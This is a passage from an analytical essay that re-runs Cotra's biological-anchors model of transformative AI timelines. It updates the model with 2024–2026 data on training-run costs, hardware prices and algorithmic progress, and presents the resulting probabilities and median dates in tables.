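| One leading developer's computing | 10 to 15% | $17–25 billion |
| Its research and development | 60 to 74% | $10–18 billion |
| Final runs of released models | 9.6% | $1.0–1.8 billion |
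| The largest of those runs | about 80% | $0.8–1.4 billion |

The largest run thus costs between 1/900 and 1/500 of the four companies' capital spending. This rough hand calculation treats OpenAI's share of existing compute as its share of new purchases and assumes that OpenAI's 2024 habits still hold.

Anthropic's accounts offer a partial check. Its computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini, and nearly $10 billion in the third, according to Epoch AI. Multiplying those amounts by four and applying the same shares gives a largest run of $1.0 billion to $1.8 billion. The research share is doubtful, however. Inference cost Anthropic 60% of its revenue in 2025. At that rate, it would have cost $7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than the company's whole computing bill. The split between research and inference must have changed, and research may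 now take well under 60% of computing spending.

A third estimate applies 2.8-fold growth to Grok 4's $490 million, which gives $1.4 billion a year later. All three estimates for 2026 fall between $0.8 billion and $1.8 billion, or about $0.6 billion to $1.5 billion in 2020 dollars. Cotra's path has $1.3 billion for that year. Actual spending started below her path and has probably come close to it by now.

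### Three sets of inputs

Each set of inputs below starts from Grok 4's cost and keeps the ceiling at 1% of GDP. Amounts are in 2020 dollars, and the saturation dates are based on a hard ceiling. Cotra's own inputs, with the 2.5-year doubling time, are included for comparison.

| Input set | Largest run in 2025 | Growth per year | Largest run in 2030 | Saturation date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | $1 billion | 1.3-fold (0.12 OOM) | $4 billion | 2047 |
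| Trend continues | $0.4 billion | 2.8-fold (0.45 OOM) | $72 billion | 2031 |
| Trend slows | $0.4 billion | 2.8-fold to 2027, then 1.5-fold (0.18 OOM) | $11 billion | 2039 |
| High case | $0.4 billion | 3.7-fold (0.57 OOM) | $280 billion | 2030 |

If the **trend continues**, the cost of the largest training run will grow 2.8-fold a year. This rate matches both the eight-month doubling time and the rise from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Computing budgets at the leading developers are growing at least as fast. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The largest run is such a small part of total AI spending that its cost could grow faster than the total for several years.

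The $72 billion run projected for 2030 would cost about $90 billion in 2026 dollars. At Epoch AI's prices for a one-gigawatt data centre, that run would occupy 14 gigawatts of data centres, worth about $540 billion, if it lasted nine months. If final runs kept their 2024 share of research computing, the developer would need a research computing budget of more than $1 trillion a year. The trend can last until 2030 only if companies put a much larger share of their computing into one run. The saturation date is less sensitive to the exact growth rate than one might expect, because spending that grows this fast reaches the ceiling quickly. Twofold annual growth from 2025 would put the date in 2035.

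The first reason to expect slower cost growth is a limit on run length. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are a poor investment, because a project that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and overtake one already under way. It expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027. Without the 1.4-fold contribution from longer runs, cost growth would fall from 2.8-fold to twofold a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, but that takes more capital.

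AI capital spending is growing more slowly than the cost of training runs has. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter rises 2.5-fold a year, which implies that spending on them grows about 1.7-fold a year after allowing for better performance per dollar. Several banks expect AI capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027, only 1.2 to 1.35 times the 2026 plans, depending on whether those include SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all spent more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. The largest data centers aren't keeping up with the trend either. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, a little over twofold growth a year.

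The 1.5-fold rate after 2027 is a judgement within this range. Twofold growth would bring saturation forward to 2034, and 1.3-fold growth would delay it to 2046, almost Cotra's date. Growth seems more likely to slow than to continue unbroken, but the timing is uncertain. In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Leading developers could also take a larger share of existing hardware, since the five best-resourced together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

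**High case.** Spending would have to grow 3.7-fold a year to go from $0.4 billion in 2025 to 1% of GDP in 2030. That is close to Epoch AI's current headline rate of 3.5-fold a year, from *Trends in AI*, which would reach the ceiling a few months later, still in 2030, if it continued. If an undisclosed run in 2025 cost $1 billion, growth of 3.1-fold a year would be enough.

The practical requirements make it hard to believe. The run would cost about $350 billion in 2026 dollars. Spread over nine months, it would occupy 55 gigawatts of data centres worth $2.1 trillion, which equals two years of the industry's capital spending at the level the banks forecast for 2027. Construction alone need not rule this out, since companies can build gigawatt-scale sites in about two years. The budget is the harder problem. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, a company that spent 1% of GDP on final runs would spend about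 10% on computing for research and development. Forlini puts Anthropic's commitments for future computing and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion, under contracts lasting up to 20 years. This run would use more than 60% of that.

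## What happens to the forecast if spending follows the 2024–2026 record?

If the cost of the largest training run keeps rising as fast as it has since 2023, the model's probability that TAI is affordable by 2030 increases from 8% to about 13%, and the probability for 2040 increases from roughly 27% to 34%. The median arrival date moves only about half a year earlier.

The table below shows the results for each of the three input sets, using the rough copy of the training requirements distribution, a 1% ceiling and 2020 values for every other input. Spending growth slows gradually near the ceiling, as in Cotra's spreadsheet, so the 2030 amounts are lower than the $72 billion and $280 billion that uninterrupted growth would give. Differences are relative to Cotra's inputs with the 2.5-year doubling time, and all the figures are worked estimates.

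| Input set | Largest run in 2030 / 2040 / 2050, in billions | Difference in OOM | Change in 2030 probability | Change in 2040 probability | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2.5-year doubling | $4 / $55 / $340 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2052 |
| Cotra, 2-year doubling | $6 / $120 / $470 | +0.1 / +0.3 / +0.1 | +0.5 | +2.7 | 2051.5 |
| Trend slows | $10 / $240 / $500 | +0.4 / +0.6 / +0.2 | +1.5 | +5.0 | 2051.5 |
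| Trend continues | $58 / $380 / $510 | +1.2 / +0.8 / +0.2 | +4.7 | +6.7 | 2051.5 |
| High case | $140 / $380 / $510 | +1.6 / +0.8 / +0.2 | +6.5 | +6.7 | 2051.5 |

The starting figure for 2040 is still the interpolated 27%, because Cotra's published outputs don't include that year. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists slightly different best guesses, 18% by 2036 and 50% by 2050, and a straight line between those also gives 27%. The true curve probably bends a little between the two dates, so the starting figure could be off by a percentage point or two, but the changes in the table depend much less on it.

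### The trend case, year by year

In this case the largest run costs $0.4 billion in 2025, and the cost doubles every eight months. Spending starts below Cotra's path, passes it in 2026 and then quickly rises far above it.

| Year | Uninterrupted growth | 1% ceiling | Trend path | Cotra's path | Gap in OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $251 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.3 billion | −0.1 |
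| 2028 | $9 billion | $266 billion | $9 billion | $2.3 billion | +0.6 |
| 2030 | $72 billion | $282 billion | $58 billion | $3.9 billion | +1.2 |
| 2032 | $580 billion | $299 billion | $197 billion | $6.8 billion | +1.5 |
| 2034 | $4.6 trillion | $318 billion | $297 billion | $12 billion | +1.4 |
| 2036 | $37 trillion | $337 billion | $334 billion | $20 billion | +1.2 |

At Cotra's hardware prices, $58 billion buys about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030, compared with 6 × 10²⁷ on her own spending path. Under the short-horizon anchor, better algorithms make each FLOP in 2030 worth about three 2020 FLOP. The training run therefore reaches about a thirtieth of that anchor's median requirement, compared with about a five-hundredth on Cotra's path. This anchor accounts for half of the 4.7-point gain. The medium-horizon anchor adds one point. The lifetime anchor adds less, partly because even Cotra's slower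 path passes its median by 2030.

The working figure of 3.5 points per order of magnitude would give a slightly smaller gain of 4.1 points. If spending kept growing at its full rate until it reached the ceiling, instead of slowing as it approached, the 2030 run would cost $72 billion and the gain would be about five points. Any gain from four to five points is a reasonable estimate.

The gap in spending is widest around 2032 and 2033, when the trend path is nearly 30 times Cotra's. The gain in probability peaks slightly later, in the mid-2030s, at about eight percentage points, which raises the 2036 estimate from 20% to about 28%. That change is noticeable but small compared with the range between Cotra's own conservative and aggressive estimates. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives those as 2% and 45% for the same year, though they also vary the model's other inputs.

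After that the gap shrinks, because the trend path has stopped growing and Cotra's hasn't. It falls to 0.8 OOM by 2040, or 0.5 if her spending doubles every two years, and to under 0.2 by 2050. The gap left at the median comes entirely from the gradual slowdown, which still holds Cotra's path slightly below the ceiling in 2052. With a hard stop, both paths would be at the same ceiling from 2047 on, and the median wouldn't move.

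The starting cost is uncertain, with a range for GPT-4.5 of about $0.1 billion to $1 billion in 2020 dollars. The gain in 2030 is 2.5 points if the trend starts at the bottom of that range and about six if it starts at the top. The saturation date varies only from 2030 to late 2032, and the 2040 figure doesn't change because spending has reached the ceiling by then either way. Poleg also notes that Epoch AI's cost data cover only some models, so the record may change as more estimates come in.

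The growth rate has a similar effect. If a run costs $0.5 billion in 2025 and costs grow 2.5-fold a year, spending reaches the ceiling in 2032 and the 2030 forecast rises by four points. Twofold growth from $0.4 billion raises it by just under two. By 2040, however, twofold growth adds 6.6 points, almost the same as 2.8-fold growth. Even if growth slows to 1.5-fold after 2027, three quarters of the 2040 gain remains. Cotra assumed 1.3-fold growth from 2025, which leaves spending far below the ceiling in 2040. Almost any faster rate closes most of that gap by then, so the 2040 result is much more robust than the 2030 one.

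Correcting Cotra's spending but not her hardware prices makes the model's compute for 2025 less accurate. At her prices, $0.4 billion buys 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, about a third of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, whereas her full $1 billion would have bought close to the estimated amount. Better prices would raise every row of the table, including Cotra's own, by about half an order of magnitude, so they would change the levels more than the differences between rows.

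### How much of the 2030 probability is still open?

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra quantified her argument that someone would already have bought TAI if it were very cheap. She set the probability to roughly zero below 10²³ FLOP, the computation used to train the game-playing system AlphaStar, reduced it by progressively less between there and 10²⁷ FLOP, and left it unchanged above that. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The bell curves in the rough copy leave out this adjustment, which is another reason to treat its results as approximate.

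The same argument applies now. Cotra's model gave about a 3% probability that TAI would be affordable by 2026, and no run has transformed the economy. If that 3% is ruled out, the probability for 2030 is about 5% with her original inputs and about 10% in the trend case. The gap is still about five points, but using observed spending now doubles the probability. This update is too strong if a project could already afford the computation and lacks only the right data or training environments.

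*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that the model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median forecast, which the paper puts around 2030. Correcting the spending path raises that chance to about 13%, and the high case raises it to 14–16%. A median around 2030 would require about 50%, so if the model is wrong, the spending forecast can account for only a small part of the error.

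### The high case

With the gradual slowdown, the run in the high case costs $140 billion in 2030 and the probability rises by 6.5 points. With a hard stop, the run costs $280 billion and the probability rises by about 8 points. At a flat 3.5 points per order of magnitude, the rise would be between 5 and 6.5 points. The range is wide because the two versions of the ceiling differ most in the year spending reaches it.

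The high case requires a budget that looked barely feasible, yet it is only about two points above the trend case in 2030, and the two are indistinguishable by 2040.

A government project is the most likely way to get there. Epoch AI found that if the United States pooled private computing resources and raised total investment in computation to a share of GDP like that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak, it could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, even allowing for limits on electric power. A run of that size is almost exactly the physical computation the high case reaches in 2030. Entering it into the model for the start of 2028 gives a probability of about 13%, compared with 5% on Cotra's path.

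Epoch AI assumed ample funding and political support, and the end of 2027 is now only a year away, so that date is no longer much use as a forecast. The analysis still suggests that chips and power would allow a run of this size by 2030 if someone decided to pay for it.

### Earlier saturation and higher ceilings

In the trend case, the saturation date moves from 2047 to 2031, with the ceiling still at 1% of GDP. The probability reaches 25% in about 2035 instead of about 2039. The date it reaches 50% moves by half a year, and the upper part of the distribution does not change.

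By contrast, tripling the spending ceiling while keeping Cotra's original growth rate barely changes the probability of arrival by 2040 but makes the median arrival date a year and a half earlier.

Under the medium-horizon anchor, the trend case also gains less probability between 2040 and 2050, about 13 or 14 percentage points compared with 19 in the original forecast. This is because its growth in affordable effective compute slows earlier. That growth is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year until the end of the 2020s, but drops to about 0.28 by the mid-2030s, when spending has flattened. On Cotra's path, growth is nearly 0.4 orders of magnitude a year for most of that time and stays well above 0.28 until the 2040s.

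A forecaster who accepts the recent spending trend should expect the probability of TAI to rise fastest in the next ten years. If TAI is still unaffordable in the mid-2030s, bigger budgets will add little after that, and its arrival will depend on cheaper hardware and better algorithms.

### Fast growth with different ceilings

The ceiling's effect on the forecast is different in the trend case because it reduces the budget by a tenth by 2029, rather than by 2038 as on Cotra's path. The next table repeats the trend case with ceilings of 0.3% and 3% of GDP. In each pair, the first figure uses Cotra's growth rate and the second uses the trend's. All changes are relative to her original forecast.

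| Ceiling (share of GDP) | Saturation date | Change in 2030 probability | Change in 2040 probability | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2042 / 2030 | under 0.1 / +3.9 | −0.9 / +2.5 | 2054.5 / 2054.5 |
| 1% | 2047 / 2031 | 0 / +4.7 | 0 / +6.7 | 2052 / 2051.5 |
| 3% | 2052 / 2032 | under 0.1 / +5.0 | +0.3 / +10.7 | 2050.5 / 2049 |

Going from the lowest of these ceilings to the highest changes the 2040 probability by little more than one percentage point with Cotra's growth rate, but by eight points with the trend's growth rate. The effect is larger with the trend's rate because spending reaches all three ceilings well before 2040, so the budgets under the lowest and highest ceilings differ by almost the full factor of ten. They already differ by nearly that much by 2035.

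The ceiling still changes the 2030 forecast by only about one point across the range. It matters somewhat less if growth slows after 2027. In that case, the 2040 gain ranges from about two points with a 0.3% ceiling to seven with a 3% ceiling.

In the 0.3% row, the probabilities for 2030 and 2040 are both higher than in Cotra's forecast, yet the median is two and a half years later. This is because spending reaches the lower limit early, stays there, and falls behind Cotra's path in about 2044. Anyone who believes the recent trend and also shares Hadshar's doubts about a 1% ceiling should therefore conclude that TAI is more likely to be affordable before 2040 than Cotra thought, but that her median is still too early.

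Removing the spending ceiling makes sense only if spending grows slowly. At Cotra's growth rate, a training run with no ceiling would cost about 2% of GDP at the median arrival date. At the 2024–2026 rate, by 2036 a single run would cost more than US GDP. With growth this fast, the forecast needs a ceiling that limits spending, and whether that ceiling is 0.3% or 3% of GDP matters more than whether costs double or triple each year.

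### If spending stalls

All three input sets assume that spending eventually reaches 1% of GDP, but it may not. In this test, spending on the largest run follows the trend until it reaches $10 billion or $30 billion in 2020 dollars, then stays there permanently.

| Spending stalls at | Year reached | Change in 2030 probability | Change in 2040 probability | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2028 | +1.4 | −5.4 | 2064 |
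| $30 billion | 2029 | +3.4 | −2.0 | 2060 |

Even if spending stalls at $10 billion, the 2030 probability is slightly above Cotra's, because her path reaches only $4 billion by then. The stall delays the forecast in later years. Her path passes $30 billion in 2037 or 2038 and reaches about 14 times that by 2052. Hardware gets cheaper by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, so even with the last algorithmic gains, making up the difference takes about eight years. The delay would be longer if hardware prices began to level off before 2060.

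A stall in spending at $30 billion acts as a very low ceiling. That amount is about 0.1% of GDP in 2030, and the share shrinks as the economy grows, so the median arrival date is later than the 2057 or 2058 that a steady 0.1% ceiling gives.

A temporary stall would affect the forecast much less. If spending paused at $30 billion in 2029 and resumed growing at Cotra's pace about eight years later, it would be back on her original path. The median would be 2052, and the higher probabilities for the early 2030s would remain. A pause at this level would delay the median only if it lasted well into the 2030s.

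It seems quite possible that spending on a training run will stall in the tens of billions of dollars. At the data centre prices used for the trend case, a nine-month run costing $30 billion would occupy about six gigawatts of data centres worth some $225 billion, which is about Amazon's total planned capital investment for 2026. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* reports that the capital going to some leading developers triples every year, and calls it plausible that these companies will run into serious economic limits before 2033. On the trend path, such a limit would arrive before spending on a run reached 1% of GDP.

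Epoch AI's material gives reasons both to expect a slowdown and to doubt one. In a discussion about AI in 2040, one of its speakers expected growth in training compute to fall below fivefold a year within two years, because data centres were taking so long to build. Longer training runs have also supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that source of growth ends once runs reach nine months. On its November 2026 dashboard, however, Epoch AI says the main trends appear set to continue through 2030. The dashboard's growth rate for training compute is an average since 2020, though, so a recent change would take time to show up in it. A slowdown still looks more likely than an unbroken trend, but nothing in the spending record so far supports predicting a permanent stall.

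The cost of single runs could also level off while total spending on AI continues to climb. In the 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, some forecasters expected AI systems to become modular, with many modest training runs producing parts that work together. Such a shift would delay the model's forecast by eight years or more, even if training all the parts took as much computation as one enormous run, because the forecast depends only on the largest single run.

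## Do hardware prices and algorithmic progress move the dates more than the ceiling does?

Most of the changes to hardware prices and algorithmic progress that the evidence supports move the dates more than changes to the ceiling do. A tenfold cut in the spending ceiling delays the median arrival date by about five and a half years, and a tenfold rise brings it forward by two. If hardware prices fell as slowly as forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected, the median would come more than eleven years later. Algorithms that became three times as efficient every year would bring the median forward by more than fourteen years without the model's limit on algorithmic gains, but would move it by only about half a year with the limit.

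These estimates come from the rough copy of the training requirements distribution. Unless stated otherwise, each calculation changes one input and leaves the rest at Cotra's 2020 values, with spending doubling every 2.5 years. The baseline gives an 8% probability of arrival by 2030, about 27% by 2040, and a median of 2052. As a test, the copy was run with the tournament's inputs. It gave 18 or 19% for 2050, compared with the roughly 20% Hadshar got by using those inputs in Cotra's own spreadsheet.

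### The level of hardware prices

In 2020 Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025. Two years later she raised the figure to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, almost ten times as much. Hadshar attributes the change to three corrections. Cotra had taken Nvidia's V100 as her reference chip, and the newer A100 was two to three times as powerful. She had used public rental prices, but large companies pay two to three times less. She had also assumed that training runs use a third of a chip's peak speed, and by 2022 they were using about half. If the first two factors are each set at 2.5, the middle of their range, the combined correction is 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4.

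This adds just under one order of magnitude (OOM) to affordable compute in every year. It raises the 2030 probability by about four percentage points and the 2040 probability by about eight, and brings the median forward by four and a half years, to 2047 or 2048.

A tenfold rise in starting spending would do the same only until the ceiling took effect, and the advantage would shrink to 0.1 OOM by 2052. The model also limits hardware prices, at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, but that limit is too far away to matter before the median arrival date.

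Measurements from 2025 support about half of the correction on a logarithmic scale. Grok 4's estimated compute and cost imply 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which is three times Cotra's original figure and a third of her corrected one.

Newer chips close much of the remaining gap. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Its figures imply that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s, the chips used as the unit for Grok 4's training time. A run as efficient as Grok 4's on those newer chips would get nearly 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. The real improvement may be smaller, because the figures use peak speeds and include only the price of the chips.

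If the true correction is half an order of magnitude, the probability rises by just under two percentage points for 2030 and by four for 2040, and the median moves to late 2049. Cotra's larger correction seems to put the median a year or two too early, but the correction should clearly move the dates earlier.

### How fast hardware gets cheaper

Changing the hardware price halving time has little effect at first and a large one later. Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years adds 0.12 OOM of compute per dollar each year. The tournament's median forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply a halving time of 4.1 years, which adds 0.07 OOM a year. The gap between them reaches 0.2 OOM by 2030, 0.7 by 2040 and nearly 1.3 by 2052.

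| Halving time | Basis | Change in 2030 probability | Change in 2040 probability | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 | +0.9 | +6.3 | 2047 |
| 2.07 years | Chips common in machine learning research | +0.4 | +2.9 | 2049 |
| 2.5 years | Cotra's assumption | 0 | 0 | 2052 |
| 2.95 years | The leading graphics chips of each period | −0.3 | −2.1 | 2055 |
| 4.1 years | Tournament forecasters | −0.8 | −5.2 | 2063.5 |

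The last row shows the largest delay from any single hardware assumption here. The shortfall in affordable effective compute grows from 0.7 OOM in 2040 to 1.3 OOM at the original median date, and then has to be made up while hardware improves slowly. By the 2050s, spending is close to the ceiling and most of the algorithmic gains have run out, so affordable effective compute grows by only about 0.11 OOM a year. At that rate, making up 1.3 OOM takes more than eleven years. Dividing the 2040 shortfall by the growth rate around the median on Cotra's inputs, about 0.17 OOM a year, would underestimate the delay at about four years.

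Past rates of price decline cover most of the range in the table. The figures of 2.07 and 2.95 years come from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*. AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, found that between 2011 and 2017 the price of the cheapest hardware fell at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or by half every 3 to 4.8 years. Over the previous 25 years, prices had fallen tenfold about every four years.

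Hardware prices have fallen much faster since 2023. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar grew 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It barely changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Because the data cover only twelve quarters and nearly all the growth came from that one jump, they are a weak basis for predicting prices in the 2040s.

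Cotra and the tournament forecasters also answered slightly different questions. The tournament forecasters predicted the retail price of ordinary computing power, while Cotra included savings specific to machine learning. Moving data accounted for 70 to 80% of the cost of a graphics chip, and she thought designs with more local memory could cut total costs by a factor of about three. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could cut them by another factor of two. Together these savings come to 0.8 OOM, enough to explain the gap between the two forecasts until about 2040. After that, the disagreement is mostly about whether new technologies such as optical computing will arrive. Cotra thought that, of all her estimates, the hardware forecast was the most likely to be knowably mistaken, and she considered it "substantially more murky" beyond 2040.

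A halving time of 4.1 years looks too slow for the next decade, but it is quite possible as an average up to 2060, and the later decades determine the median.

### Where Cotra's algorithmic halving times came from

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the FLOP needed for transformative AI every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. She wrote that she had spent less time on this assumption than on any other major part of the model.

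Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. They trained leading open-source models from 2012 to 2019 until each one matched AlexNet, the best-known classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra also cited software for a standard set of optimisation problems, where the time to reach a solution on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months over 21 years.

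Cotra then lengthened these halving times. Researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear benchmark, but they can't yet measure progress on training a transformative model, so they have to improve it through proxies. The model might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision and language. Cotra said there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of the adjustment. Working backwards from the published numbers, Hadshar estimates that Cotra multiplied the halving times by about 1.7.

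Estimates of algorithmic progress in language models are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 article by the researcher Anson Ho, collects them. One of the best known, from a 2024 analysis of hundreds of models, is about threefold a year, or 0.48 OOM a year, compared with 0.09 to 0.15 in Cotra's model. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the model's error to this input.

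### A second ceiling

Cotra's model caps algorithmic progress, just as it caps spending. The cap ranges from 2 orders of magnitude for the anchors that require the least compute to 5 for the evolution anchor, because she thought there should be less room for improvement where TAI already requires fairly little compute.

Algorithms reach these limits between 2045 and 2058 at Cotra's own rates, and between 2029 and 2035 if they improve threefold a year. The total gain is the same in both cases, so the faster rate mainly raises the probabilities for early dates. The 2030 probability rises by about seven points, to 14 or 15%, and the 2040 probability rises by about the same amount. At Cotra's rates, most of the gain would have arrived by the early 2050s anyway, so the median moves only to 2051 or 2052.

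The result is very different without the maximum.

| Rate of algorithmic progress | Cotra's maxima | Each maximum raised by 2 OOM | No maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's halving times | 2052 | 2050 | 2050 |
| Threefold a year | 2051.5 | 2041.5 | 2037.5 |

Changing only the rate of algorithmic progress brings the median forward by half a year, and removing only the maximum on that progress brings it forward by two years. Doing both brings it forward by fourteen and a half years. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, each of the first two tenfold increases in the maximum brings the median forward by about five years, close to the effect of a tenfold increase in spending.

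This explains some apparently contradictory statements about the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic, wrote an imaginary dialogue in which Open Philanthropy defends the model. *Moore's Law*, a commentary on the dialogue, summarizes one reply as saying that the model isn't very sensitive to the algorithmic term. That is true of the median when the maxima are in place. Similarly, when Hadshar lengthened the tournament's algorithmic halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years, the outputs hardly changed. The retrospective concludes the opposite, that this one input spoiled the forecast, but that holds only if gains continue past Cotra's limits.

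There is a good case for raising the limits on algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency had tripled every year since 2020, it would have grown about 700-fold by 2026, well past the hundredfold maximum for the short-horizon anchor. Either that maximum is too low or efficiency on today's language tasks is a poor guide to how much compute training TAI will take.

Removing the limits completely is harder to defend, but the results before 2040 don't depend on absurd assumptions. By late 2037, algorithmic progress would have cut the compute requirement by six orders of magnitude. Under the medium-horizon anchor, the median would fall from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is still tens of thousands of times the 10²⁴ FLOP or so that a human brain performs by age 32 on Cotra's central estimate. Under the lifetime anchor, the requirement would fall to 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the brain's total,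 which is a much bolder assumption. But that anchor carries only 5% of the weight, and restoring its limit would lower the 2037 probability by about half a percentage point.

### Is threefold a year the right rate?

Without the maximum, the rate matters more than any other input, and published estimates of the rate range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looks at models that reached a given capability with less training compute than any before them. It fits a line for each capability level and takes a subjectively weighted average of the slopes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale, and its main method gives about sixfold progress a year. Ho's own guess, which includes the later stages of training that most studies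 miss, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress from prices. It finds that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. The fall is about threefold a year when the data are limited to open models, to control for changes in competition, and the effect of cheaper hardware is removed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools that result with three estimates based on training and gets 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold.

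The lowest estimates of algorithmic progress come from experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small language models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023. They can account for a 3,360-fold gain over that period, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 analysis. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size stay fixed.

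| Gain per year | Basis | Median with no maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2- to 1.4-fold | Cotra's adjusted halving times | 2050 |
| 1.6-fold | Fixed data and model size | 2045.5 |
| 2.1-fold | Reconstruction of gains from 2012 to 2023 | 2041 |
| 2.5-fold | Pool of four estimates | 2039 |
| 3-fold | Prices of open models, net of hardware | 2037.5 |
| 6-fold | Many benchmarks on one scale | 2034 |
| 10-fold | Ho's guess, all stages of training | 2032.5 |
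| 60-fold | Catching up with an existing capability | 2029.5 |

With Cotra's maxima in place, every row from 1.6-fold down would give the same median, between 2051 and 2052.

The 60-fold figure is the least suitable for Cotra's model. The first project to train TAI can't copy known methods or train on a stronger model's outputs, as a developer catching up with an existing capability can. Ho notes that DistilBERT, an early language model trained on such outputs, kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

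The middle of the table is also less certain than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that three sources put the halving time at six to eight months, or about three- to fourfold progress a year. But one measures training compute, another measures the price of running finished models, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Ho also describes a criticism of the 2024 analysis, which he co-wrote. The criticism is that the analysis assumes every developer has equally good algorithms at any given time, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

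Better data may account for much of the measured progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained typical model designs from different years on public data from different years, then tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They credit most of the progress to data. Better data still counts as algorithmic progress in Cotra's model if it lowers the FLOP needed for TAI. But data chosen to improve scores on short, well-defined tasks may help less with tasks that take weeks.

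### When algorithms depend on spending

Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gain they could explain depends on the size of the training run. The largest part comes from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with transformers, the design behind current language models. In their small experiments, the transformer needed 8 to 29 times less computation than the LSTM, depending on how good the result had to be. The extrapolated advantage for 2023 training runs is 352-fold. Better balancing of model size against data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of only 2.6.

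Cotra's training requirements assume 2020 algorithms, which already included transformers, so the 352-fold gain can't be counted again. The other two factors multiply to less than tenfold. If all of that gain came between 2017 and 2023, progress was about 1.5-fold a year, barely faster than the fastest rate she assumes. This estimate leaves out most improvements in data and the recent gains from training models to reason, so it is probably too low for the period since 2023. But it shows that a high rate measured from 2012 can't simply be carried forward from 2020.

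If future breakthroughs resemble the transformer, developers will need ever larger training runs to benefit from them, so the spending ceiling would also limit algorithmic gains. Over the period studied, the compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, or 0.61 orders of magnitude. Scale-dependent gains made up 88% of the algorithmic total, or 0.28 orders of magnitude a year. Each order of magnitude of extra compute therefore came with almost half an order of magnitude of algorithmic gain.

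On Cotra's spending path, where physical compute grows by 0.24 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, the same relationship gives algorithmic progress of 0.15 OOM a year, which is exactly the rate she uses for the medium-horizon anchor. Once spending reaches the ceiling, algorithmic progress falls to about 0.10 OOM a year. A tenfold cut in the ceiling would eventually reduce effective compute by almost 1.5 OOM instead of 1 OOM.

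This calculation is speculative. Ho points out that the experiments stop below 10¹⁸ FLOP and the authors extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. He also notes that capabilities improved over the year before his article without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than larger scale does. Still, a forecaster who accepts this account should give the spending ceiling more weight than a simple comparison of inputs suggests.

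### All the inputs updated together

The fully updated case uses Cotra's 2022 hardware correction. Spending starts at $0.4 billion in 2025 and grows 2.8-fold a year, while algorithms improve threefold a year, with no maximum on the gains. The spending ceiling stays at 1% of GDP.

With the algorithm, hardware and spending changes combined, the median is 2034 or 2035. The probability of arrival is about 29% by 2030 and nearly 70% by 2040, after adjusting for the rough copy's tendency to run high in the upper half of the distribution. Algorithms account for most of the shift, bringing the median to 2037 or 2038 by themselves. Adding the hardware correction moves it a little over a year earlier, and adding the spending trend moves it nearly two years earlier still.

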